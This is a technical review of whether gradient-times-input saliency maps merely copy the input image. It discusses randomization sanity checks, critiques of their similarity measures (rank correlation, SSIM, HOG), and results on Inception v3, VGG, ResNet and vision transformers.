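Adebayo and colleagues applied four methods to the small network, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and the resulting maps resembled the output of an edge detector. Because the network has no biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input for this network. They suggested only tentatively that stacked convolutional layers might behave the same way.

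The effect is probably not strong in the plain gradient of larger networks. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied a network with one convolutional layer, many random filters and a random weight from each unit to the logit. They proved that its gradient map approaches Gaussian noise as the number of filters grows. They extended the argument to deeper networks and tested it on a photograph of a tabby cat. The gradient maps from a small network with 256 filters and from a VGG-16 with random weights both looked like noise.

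The two results are compatible because the networks combine their units differently. Adebayo and colleagues gave every unit a weight of +1 in the logit, so the effects of neighbouring units add up. In Nie and colleagues' network, the weights are as often negative as positive, so any pattern the photograph creates in the active units cancels out.

Another theorem from Nie and colleagues clarifies the role of the signs in guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. A filter is active on an image patch when the two point in broadly the same direction, so the average of many active random filters points in the direction of the patch. If every active filter has a positive weight, adding these averages over all the patches rebuilds the image.

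They estimated that about a thousand random 3 by 3 pixel colour filters would be enough for a close reconstruction. By the same reasoning, if Adebayo and colleagues' small network had many filters, its plain gradient should show much of the photograph, because all its output weights are positive. The gradient of a more ordinary random network has no such bias towards the image.

### How random a gradient is

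Nie and colleagues' result supports the case against the product because it suggests that the gradient is less likely to contain edges. If the gradient of an untrained network looks like noise, its gradient times input map is a photograph multiplied by noise, which is what Adebayo and colleagues constructed. Their random vectors are a reasonable substitute for the gradients of untrained convolutional networks with many filters.

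Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, offer more indirect support. They built random ReLU networks with a single input and plotted the derivative at 256 points along a line. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with no visible relation between neighboring points. They proved that, for typical inputs in a fully connected network, the correlation between gradients at two inputs falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers, so it is about 0.001 after ten layers.

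Skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers, slow this decay considerably. Balduzzi and colleagues' formula predicts a correlation of 0.7 for one kind of 100-layer residual network and 0.1 for another, depending on how strongly the network scales each layer's output. The random-vector model may therefore fit older designs such as VGG better than residual networks. Balduzzi and colleagues also compared derivatives at different inputs, whereas a saliency map compares derivatives at different pixels of one input, so their results do not directly show that a map will look like noise.

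Both analyses describe networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the gradients to look less like noise as a network learns. Nie and colleagues expected the gradient map of a trained network to emphasise pixels relevant to the class, and they found some evidence that it carries information about the class. In a trained VGG-16, the gradient map changed greatly when they switched from one class's logit to another's. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between the maps for two random classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation. A product map changes too, because the gradient is one of its factors.

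Gupta and Arora showed that gradient times input maps can copy the outline of the input and still change with the class being explained. They used a version of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional classifier, adapted to MNIST and trained. They gave it an image of a handwritten 3 and made maps for the logits of several digits. The 3 was clearly visible in every map, but the signs of the pixel scores differed. The maps for "7" and "5" tended to give positive scores to pixels that belong in those digits and negative scores to pixels that don't. A viewer who looked only for a recognisable digit would have seen a 3 each time and missed these differences.

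Gupta and Arora also used the random-vector argument, but noted that it fails for trained networks, whose gradients are partly aligned with the image. Their alignment figure is 0.1 to 0.2, and squaring it shows that only 1% to 4% of the gradient's squared length lies in the direction of the image. The alignment figure doesn't show whether the other 96% or more is noise or the most informative part of the map.

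The formula for random vectors also suggests that the photograph determines less of the product map when a network's gradient is distributed more unevenly. For normal noise, the variance of log|u_i| is π²/8. The variance is greater for a gradient that is large on a few pixels and tiny on most others. If it were 4, the correlation due to the photograph would drop from 0.34 to 0.13 for light intensity, assuming that the two gradients were unrelated to each other and to the image.

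### What a recognisable outline is worth as evidence

Suppose a product map shows the outline of a bird. This is evidence that the network identifies the bird by its outline only if networks that ignore the outline would usually give maps without it. The random-vector experiment shows that even a gradient that carries no information can give a recognisable picture. The outline's appearance in the map is therefore very weak evidence that the network used it.

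Adebayo and colleagues made a similar point with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training data. On photographs of a junco (a small bird), an ear of corn and a terrier, it produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Edges often coincide with the object a person would consider relevant, so the pictures look like sensible explanations. Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias, since a viewer who already expects the network to look at the bird will accept any drawing of the bird.

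Guided backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge detector most, so this comparison is weaker evidence about gradient times input than the result with random vectors. But it shows that a plausible location is no better evidence of the model's reasoning than a recognisable shape, because an edge detector would also put most of its marks in the right place in a photograph with one large object in the middle.

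The argument applies only to structure that the photograph alone could have produced. If a map marks the bird's beak but not an equally bright and detailed branch, multiplication by the photograph does not explain the difference. It also does not explain a region whose sign flips when the map is computed for another class. Such features must come from the gradient, although an untrained network can also produce a few of them by chance.

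The random vectors show that a noisy gradient is enough to produce a recognisable picture, but a trained network's gradient might produce a similar picture and also carry information about the decision. Testing this requires making maps from a trained network, then replacing its weights with random ones and comparing the maps.

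## Whether the maps change when the network's weights or labels are randomized

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so it couldn't learn how the images relate to their true classes. In both tests, they compared the resulting maps with those a normally trained network produced for the same images.

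If the intact and randomized networks produce similar maps, what the maps share can't depend on anything only the intact network learned, so it can't help someone find faults in that network. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example that if an explanation of CT scans stays the same after the diagnoses are randomly assigned, it can't be explaining the relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative. For example, a map of fresh random noise would pass easily.

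### How the weights were randomized

The largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier for ImageNet photographs with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%. The others were small ReLU networks for MNIST digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2% test accuracy. The other was fully connected, with layers of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units, and reached 98.7%.

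In the main procedure, cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the output layer's weights with draws from a truncated normal distribution and made a new map. They then randomized each earlier layer in turn, keeping the later ones randomized and making a new map each time, until no trained layers were left. For Inception v3, they randomized one block at a time, in 17 steps, and also reset the biases and batch normalization values. Draws from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

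Another test randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

The early steps of the cascade are harder to interpret than the last one. After the first step, the classifier's predictions are worthless, but the lower layers still respond to the edges and textures they learned to detect. A map that stays similar at this stage may reflect those trained layers. At the last step, only the architecture and the image remain the same, so any similarity must come from them.

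### Four measures of likeness

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four scores. Two of the scores are Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the signed maps and the other on their absolute values. These two correlations can differ widely.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 | 5 | −6 |
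| Randomized network | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 5 | 6 |

Three of the six signs have flipped and the sizes are unchanged, so the absolute-value correlation is exactly 1, while the signed correlation is −0.03. The absolute-value maps look identical, even though half the pixels count for the class in one network and against it in the other.

The third score, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within windows 5 pixels wide. The fourth uses a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), where "gradients" means changes in brightness across the map, not the network's derivatives. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, tallies the directions of the brightness changes in each cell, and correlates the tallies of the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG similarity only for ImageNet photographs, and on signed maps.

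Gradient times input maps of 50 photographs were compared with random Gaussian masks, and pairs of noise masks were compared with each other. All four average scores were within 0.003 of zero, so a clearly positive score does indicate shared structure, though not where that structure came from. It could come from the photograph, because the maps from the trained and randomized networks had both been multiplied by it and the random masks had not.

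### The outline stays and the signs change

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the gradient times input map for a photograph of a junco still showed a recognisable bird. The maps also remained similar by absolute-value rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients behaved in much the same way, and its SSIM curve on Inception v3 coincided with that of gradient times input. Randomizing single layers also left the structure of the input visible in both methods' maps.

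The plain gradient is the most useful comparison because it uses the same network and random weights and lacks only the multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues found that the gradient map was sensitive to the weights and counted it among the methods that pass. They had been more critical of it in an earlier workshop paper, where they reported that the rank correlation for both the gradient and integrated gradients dropped at first but then held up remarkably well while they randomized the middle blocks of Inception v3. They later added a note that the conference paper supersedes the workshop paper and addresses objections from Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients.

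"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports outright failures for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. The result for gradient times input and integrated gradients was mixed: the maps still looked similar after randomization, but the signed ranking of pixels changed. The paper warns that looking at the maps does not distinguish networks with similar architectures and very different weights.

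Some later accounts are less careful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes from the shuffled-label test that any method which multiplies the map by the input "is strange", while the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM pass. That conclusion is defensible based on how the maps look, but it ignores the signs of their values.

### Why the signed correlation falls at once

The collapse of the signed correlation shows that the map responded to the weights, but this is weaker evidence in the product's favour than it seems, because simple algebra explains most of the collapse.

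A logit is a weighted sum of the units h_j in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. The gradient times input score of pixel i is therefore

x_i · Σ w_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i

where the w_j are the weights of the output layer. Reversing the sign of every w_j reverses the sign of every score in the map. If the new weights come from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, a set of weights and its reverse are equally likely. Their maps have equal and opposite signed rank correlations with the original map. Averaged over many random draws, the signed correlation must therefore be exactly zero, from the first step of the cascade to the last.

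The same argument applies to the plain gradient and integrated gradients, whose scores are also weighted sums of this kind. Adebayo and colleagues found that the signed curves for all three methods coincided on Inception v3, which is consistent with this argument.

A useless method could produce the same signed result. If a map were just the photograph multiplied by one output weight for the chosen class, it would be a perfect copy of the photograph, in positive or negative, and its signed correlation would still average zero. The signed result therefore shows that the map depends on the output weights, which nobody doubted, but not that the pattern within the map reflects anything the network learned.

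Reversing the weights' signs leaves the absolute-value map unchanged, so this argument doesn't force its correlation to zero, but a high correlation still needs an explanation. In the early steps of randomization, the trained lower layers may explain it. After full randomization, the possible explanations are the input factor and the architecture, and the plain gradient from the same network gives an idea of how much the architecture contributes.

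Because of this split, the display settings also matter a great deal. Captum draws absolute values by default, which removes the signs, the part of the map that changed. A signed map in red and blue keeps them, but the viewer has to look at the colours and ignore the more obvious outline.

The outline that the two maps share can't show what training added. A defender of the method can still argue that each map correctly records what the pixels contributed to its own network's logit.

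### Networks trained on shuffled labels

The second test uses a trained network instead of one with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels completely, so that an image of a 7 might carry the label "2", and trained the network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorising the training images. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

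The plain gradient maps changed substantially. In the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps, the signs of the scores changed, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Gupta and Arora got a similar result with gradient times input on their MNIST version of AlexNet. After they trained the network on randomized data, the map of a handwritten 3 still showed the 3.

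These results are less surprising given that the background in Adebayo and colleagues' MNIST images is zero. The product can therefore mark only the strokes of the digit, however the network was trained. Only the sign and size of the scores within the strokes could vary, and the signs did change.

The digit test therefore shows imprinting clearly, but it is a poor measure of how much occurs in other images. Adebayo and colleagues saw similar effects on Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes also lie on a black background. The dispute is mostly about ImageNet photographs, which have few pixels at exactly zero, and they did not run the shuffled-label test on those.

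The zero background also explains why the plain gradient did better here. It can be large anywhere, including in the empty background, so its maps can differ more. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the MNIST comparison for integrated gradients and found that the versions without the multiplication showed almost no structure from the input.

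### Later tests of the product itself

Few repetitions of the randomization test have included gradient times input. Gupta and Arora ran the cascading version on VGG-19 and compared gradient times input with their own variant, Competitive Gradient times Input, which computes a map for every class and, roughly, keeps a pixel only if the chosen class has the highest or lowest score there. They found the variant much more sensitive to randomization than ordinary gradient times input.

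The variant still multiplies by the input, and its maps change partly because randomization leaves fewer pixels in them. With random weights, no class has an advantage, so the chosen class should have the highest or lowest score at about 2 pixels in 10 for a ten-class problem, and about 2 in 1,000 for ImageNet. A map with so few pixels left can't show much of a bird. This doesn't make the variant bad, but its success might not mean that the multiplication is harmless once the classes are compared, because an outline can disappear when the map is thinned out.

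The clearest recent numbers for gradient times input are in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which splits a network into two simpler parts and derives new saliency methods from them. As a check, the paper adds Gaussian noise to the last three layers of VGG16 and compares maps over a set of ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Signed rank correlation | SSIM | HOG similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
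| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradient | (0.42) | 0.35 | 0.19 |

As in the 2018 results, the two measures disagree for gradient times input, with a signed correlation near zero and an SSIM well above zero. Gradient times input and integrated gradients behave almost identically, which gives some support to using results on one as a guide to the other.

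The plain gradient's 0.42 is in brackets because it is probably not a signed correlation. Standard software returns the absolute value of the gradient by default, and the row seems to come from such software. If so, the gradient's SSIM and HOG figures also describe an absolute-value map and are only loosely comparable with the product's.

The test also randomized only the last three layers of VGG16, which hold about 90% of its weights, and left the 13 convolutional layers below them as trained. Those intact layers may preserve much of the maps' structure on their own, since the absolute gradient map kept a correlation of 0.42 without being multiplied by the input. The product's SSIM of 0.62 therefore doesn't measure imprinting.

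### Full randomization of newer networks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested three pretrained networks on 565 ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional, while ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and relates them to each other through attention. The study randomized every convolutional and linear layer but left the normalization layers and some parts of the transformer as trained.

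The tests covered the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and ε-LRP, but not gradient times input. Each cell gives the rank correlation of absolute values, then the HOG similarity.

| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | ε-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.34 / 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.30 |

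Integrated gradients kept more of the original map than the plain gradient did on every network and by both measures. On VGG-16, the plain gradient kept almost nothing. On ResNet-50, however, it kept a correlation of 0.15, about half of what integrated gradients kept, so the input factor can't fully explain why the maps stayed similar there. The trained normalization layers may have contributed.

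The ε-LRP results on VGG-16 are probably the closest thing to a result for gradient times input, because the two methods give the same scores in a ReLU network when ε is very small. The match is not exact, since the researchers tried values of ε from 0.01 to 2 and reported results for the one that located objects best. The two methods are not equivalent in the transformer, which uses other kinds of units.

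For ordinary image files, the earlier formula for a photograph multiplied by pure noise gives a correlation of 0.09 if black is zero, as in the integrated gradients maps, and 0.45 if the values are spread evenly around zero, which is closer to what ε-LRP multiplies by. The measured VGG-16 values are 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.34 for ε-LRP. The formula describes logarithms, not ranks, so close agreement would be a coincidence, but it puts the two methods in the right order and the sizes are plausible. Multiplication by the photograph could therefore account for most of the similarity that remains in VGG-16.

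None of these correlations is close to 1, so fully randomizing the network changes the ranking of the pixels substantially, even with signs ignored. The claim that the maps only copy the input image is therefore too strong for these networks, although a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 across thousands of pixels can be enough for a viewer to recognise the same bird in both maps.

Larger networks don't seem to make the maps less sensitive to randomized weights. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomized weights in classifiers of cats and dogs and measured how far the maps degraded. For every method except Grad-CAM, the maps degraded more in ResNet-101 than in the much smaller ResNet-18. Integrated gradients maps degraded by nearly the same amount in a base-size and a large vision transformer. The methods named in the paper include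 the gradient and integrated gradients but not gradient times input.

*Playing the Network Backward* describes the gradient as the result of many random walks back through the network from the logit to the pixels, and measures how much the walks differ between two networks on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomizing layers raised the distance from the trained network towards the level for two unrelated random networks, which was at least 0.94. Yet the images whose walks changed most were not the ones whose saliency maps changed most. At a matched stage of the randomization, the rank correlation between the two kinds of change never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value.

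They tested this on the gradient and on another form of LRP, and they accept that a map which looks the same after randomization is still inadequate for debugging. They traced the loss to the step that turns the calculation into a picture. In gradient times input, that step includes multiplying by the input image, so two networks that work in entirely different ways can still give maps with the same outline.

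## Whether the similarity scores are a fair test

A third view is that the outline in a gradient times input map comes mostly from the image, while the signs of the scores carry the information about the model. If so, a similarity score that ignores signs measures the outline and leaves out the information about the model. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients came close to this view in their 2018 reply. Later critics went further and questioned the randomization test itself.

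### Zeros that every network shares

Adebayo and colleagues' workshop paper reported rank correlations of nearly 1 between integrated gradients maps from trained and randomized networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded in *A Note About*, where they tested only integrated gradients, on 50 randomly chosen MNIST digits. They traced the high correlations to the analysis taking absolute values and counting pixels that could only score zero.

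Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero in any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Gradient times input also gives black pixels a score of zero when black is coded as zero, so this part of the reply applies to it too.

Two absolute-value maps with many zeros in common have a high rank correlation even if they are otherwise unrelated, because the same pixels rank lowest in both. Sundararajan and Taly showed this with random positive vectors of 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image. When half the entries were shared zeros, the correlation was above 0.8.

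A short calculation agrees. If a fraction p of the pixels are shared zeros, and the other pixels have a rank correlation of r, the correlation over the whole image is approximately

(3p + (1 − p)² r) / (3p + (1 − p)²)

| Shared zeros | Other pixels unrelated (r = 0) | r = 0.42 | Other pixels ranked identically (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

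On a typical digit, the correlation is at least 0.98 unless the other pixels differ systematically, so a value near 1 is not evidence that the network's weights don't matter.

### The similarity that remains

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels. The absolute-value correlation dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. For comparison, they multiplied an image by each of two random vectors. The correlation between the two products averaged 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.413 to 0.437.

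The similarity left on the non-zero pixels is therefore close to what multiplying by the image produces on its own, as in the earlier formula for a photograph multiplied by noise. Sundararajan and Taly gave the same explanation, that the input factor isn't random and so limits how far the correlation can fall. In effect, they measured imprinting in their own method, though only on handwritten digits.

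When the scores kept their signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero. Shared zeros don't inflate a signed correlation in the same way, because they rank in the middle, between the negative and positive scores. But the fall to zero is weak evidence about learning, because random output weights are enough to cause it.

This answers the numerical claim well. The near-perfect correlations came from the black background, and most of what remained came from multiplying by the input. Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper's results didn't show it to be untrustworthy.

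### What a viewer still sees

The black pixels excluded from the correlation still appear in the saliency maps. A viewer recognises an 8 partly because the area around it is blank, and that area is blank in every network's map. Leaving those pixels out makes the correlation a fairer measure of the network's influence, but a worse measure of how alike two maps look.

Sundararajan and Taly blamed the visual similarity on absolute values too, and recommended showing positive and negative scores separately. In their signed maps of an 8, parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative as they randomized the network. The trained network's maps seemed to highlight whole strokes, while those from randomized networks looked disjointed. A viewer could learn to look for this difference, but Sundararajan and Taly showed it for only a few digits and did not test it on viewers. The digit's shape also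 remains visible in the signed maps.

They pointed out that rescaling the pictures causes a second loss of information. The sum of the scores, which completeness ties to the logit, approached zero as they randomized the network, but rescaling each picture to the full range of brightness hid this change. Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled their maps, to run from −1 to 1. They acknowledged that this hides the total but argued that it would not affect how people perceive the maps.

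The total may not be a reliable sign of learning anyway. The random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which tends to make the logits small. Larger random weights could have given a large total.

Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the visualizations need more work, because people who use saliency maps on images look at the pictures rather than the numbers. Their reply does not settle whether a viewer shown a signed map would notice that the network had learned nothing.

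### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the use of the test for ranking saliency methods. One of their arguments starts from the formula for SSIM. For a small window in two maps, A and B, the score is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average scores in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and σ_AB is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of possible values.

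In the randomization test, a low SSIM counts as good because it means that the map has changed. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

This is almost zero when the variances are much larger than C₂. Binder and colleagues proved that, for fixed averages and variances, no pair of maps with a positive covariance can score better, so pure noise gets the best score even though it explains nothing.

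Other measures have the same weakness. The researchers proved a matching result for rank correlation and also considered the average squared difference between maps. If each map is scaled so that its average squared score is 1, two unrelated maps with a mean of zero have an average squared difference of 2. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value in the experiments.

A method can score better on the randomization test by producing noisier maps. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues noted that gradient times input inherits this noise. The low similarity of its maps after randomization could mean that the method responds to what the network learned, or only that the maps are noisy. A smoother method that responds just as strongly to the weights would get a worse score.

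### Why two SSIM results disagree

After randomization, gradient times input had a low SSIM in Binder and colleagues' experiments, whereas its SSIM had stayed well above zero in the 2018 experiments. The scaling of the maps is a likelier explanation for this difference than the change of networks from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute score. Binder and colleagues divided by the root mean square, a measure of the typical score. As they explain in their supplement, the largest absolute score is an unstable basis for comparison because it depends on a few extreme pixels and tends to grow with the number of pixels.

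If a few pixels have extreme scores, dividing by the largest pushes nearly all the others towards zero. The variances in most windows may then be small compared with C₂, which would make the second factor in the SSIM formula close to 1 even for unrelated maps. The table uses C₂ = 0.0036, the usual value for a range of −1 to 1.

| Largest score compared with the typical score | Typical score after dividing by the largest | Second SSIM factor for unrelated maps |
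|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 20 times | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 50 times | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Dividing by the root mean square makes the typical score 1. With the same constant, the factor for unrelated maps is then 0.002.

Adebayo and colleagues' calibration would probably not have revealed this problem, because they compared the saliency maps with Gaussian noise. The largest value in such noise is only about four or five times its typical value, so the noise fills much more of the range and the constants have little effect.

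The signs of the pixel values also suggest that the constants in the SSIM formula kept the scores high. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM on signed maps, and the signed rank correlation had already fallen to zero. Random output weights make the covariance in each window average zero as well, so it is hard to see another explanation.

The photograph may still have raised the SSIM, because both product maps are nearly blank wherever its pixel values are close to zero. But an SSIM that is high for this reason is poor evidence that the maps share detail. The absolute-value rank correlation is better evidence that the outline remains, at least in images with few pixels at exactly zero, because rescaling a map doesn't change its ranking.

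### What random upper layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that maps *should* stay somewhat similar when only the upper layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map scores that pixel near zero both before and after the randomization.

They showed this on VGG-16 by keeping the network up to layer 12 and randomizing everything above it. The LRP maps from five random draws still marked a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, but not the surface of a lake or the grass.

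Strong activity in the intact layers also tends to keep its influence. Consider a unit with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, that receives two equally large groups of inputs. Every input in the strong group is at least K times as large as any input in the weak group. Given that the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem puts the probability that the weak group contributes even more at no more than

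1/2 − arctan(K)/π

For K = 10, this is about 3%, so the strongly active regions will usually dominate the output, whichever random weights are drawn. They also proved that if two inputs feed only the same unit, gradient times input gives the larger absolute score to the one that contributes more to that unit.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, much of the signal bypassed that layer, so the 1,000 class logits remained clearly correlated with their old values. The LRP map barely changed, and a complete change would have misrepresented a network that still behaved much as before.

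This objection is sound for the early steps of the randomization test, but it weakens as the randomization moves down the network, because by the last step no trained layers are left to preserve anything.

After full randomization, the theorem about strong and weak inputs also applies to the first layer, whose inputs are the pixels themselves. If black is coded as zero, bright pixels will tend to dominate under almost any random weights. Their large scores are correct as contributions, but they would be large whatever the network had learned. The same reasoning that justifies similar maps after partial randomization therefore implies that gradient times input will copy the input image after full randomization.

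### Good on one test and poor on another

Binder and colleagues began to doubt the test because its results conflicted with those from occlusion, which removes parts of an image and measures how the prediction changes. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the same three networks. For each map, they found the 30 patches with the highest average scores and replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. If the map is good, replacing these patches should quickly lower the network's prediction.

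Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients. Those three methods had done better than guided backpropagation on the randomization test.

The occlusion test isn't neutral either. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting pixels to zero, but the test blurs them, which removes only texture. A smooth, bright patch can have a high product score yet look almost the same after blurring. Binder and colleagues accepted that occlusion creates unnatural images and that the choice of replacement affects the result.

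*Hidden Monotonicity* reports a similar ranking with a different replacement value, the image's average. Its test replaces pixels starting with the highest-scoring and records how far the class's logit drops. The table gives the area under the curve of that drop over the first 20% of pixels, so higher is better.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 2.30 | 1.76 |
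| LRP | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.23 |
| Random scores | 1.59 | 1.07 |

This comparison somewhat favours the top two methods, because the researchers used separate validation images to choose the layer at which to compute those methods' maps. They also ranked pixels for integrated gradients by absolute value, which removes pixels that count against the class along with those that support it. That can't fully explain the method's weaker result, since they treated LRP the same way in ResNet18 and it still did much better. The table has no result for gradient times input.

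Guided backpropagation may still be copying the image even if it does well on occlusion tests. Classifiers often rely on the detailed parts of a photograph, so a map that marks detail can find important pixels without depending much on the network. Equally, if a map changes a great deal when the weights change, that doesn't prove it has found the pixels the network relies on. This second limitation matters more for gradient times input.

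### How the task affects the result

A trained and an untrained network might reasonably give the same map for some images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued this for MNIST, where the digit is the only thing in the picture. If a random network happens to represent the image well, its map may highlight the digit, which is also what the trained network's map should highlight. The similarity then comes from the task, not from a fault in the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspected that ImageNet photographs, with one centred object, have the same problem.

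They built tasks in which the right map should differ from an untrained network's map:

- Half the MNIST images lost their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones.
- Some digits had a rectangle or an empty circle added. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- Pairs of small ImageNet photographs showed, for example, an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the object from one group of classes, and a ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

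Yona and Greenfeld tested only the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. In the espresso example, the two methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but highlighted both photographs for a random one. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, now passed. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart, since both methods passed once the task was suitable. They based this on example maps and gave no similarity scores.

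According to Binder and colleagues, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* also found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

The argument about tasks supports gradient times input only weakly. In the 2018 experiments, the plain gradient's maps did change on the same images and networks, so the task alone didn't force the maps to look alike. The input factor is still the most likely cause of the similarity. The paired photographs would test gradient times input well, because both halves of the picture have similar input factors. If the map marked the espresso and not the baboon, the difference would have to come from the gradient.

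### How the measure decides the verdict

Two experiments from 2026 show that the choice of similarity measure can reverse a result. In one, reported in *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) randomized all the weights of a small vision transformer for medical images and compared maps from before and after for 28 examples. The network produces its own map, which gives each of 196 patches a positive score. The original and randomized versions of this map had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that the weights hardly mattered. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and they shared only 10.9% of their top-scoring tenth of patches, close to the 10% or so expected by chance.

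Cosine similarity is misleading here because the maps are smooth and positive. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary by only about 20% around their average have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

Angelakis judged integrated gradients to be the method most clearly sensitive to the weights on every measure, with a cosine of 0.628 and a rank correlation of 0.086. But the method's overlap in top patches was 22.5%, more than twice the chance level and the second highest of the six methods, so it looks rather less sensitive by overlap than by cosine. Angelakis did not test gradient times input.

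*Hidden Monotonicity* partially randomized VGG16 and tested both gradient times input and a new method, SplitLRP, which applies ε-LRP to a network rewritten to have no negative weights.

| Method | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.999 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Measured by rank correlation, the product's map changed almost entirely and SplitLRP's map hardly changed, but SplitLRP's map changed more when measured by SSIM. The measures can disagree this much because SSIM depends on the size of the scores and rank correlation does not.

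The researchers attributed SplitLRP's near-perfect rank correlation to exploding gradients. With no negative weights, nothing cancels as values pass backward through the network, and they grow so large that changes in the last layers barely affect the pattern. Although the researchers describe SplitLRP as essentially a scaled gradient times input on the rewritten network, this result reflects a numerical problem in the method more than it reflects the input image.

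*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ways to repair the test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops them further. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing the two maps. A map that is already noisy can't become much more complex, so noise should no longer improve the score. This version doesn't detect imprinting directly, though, because a map can become more complex and still keep the outline of the photograph.

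### What passing and failing show

Binder and colleagues recommended using the test only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. A map that passes depends on the weights but may not highlight the pixels that matter to the network's output.

A failure is more informative because it shows that whatever the two maps share did not come from training, provided that the whole network is random and the similarity doesn't come from pixels that can only score zero.

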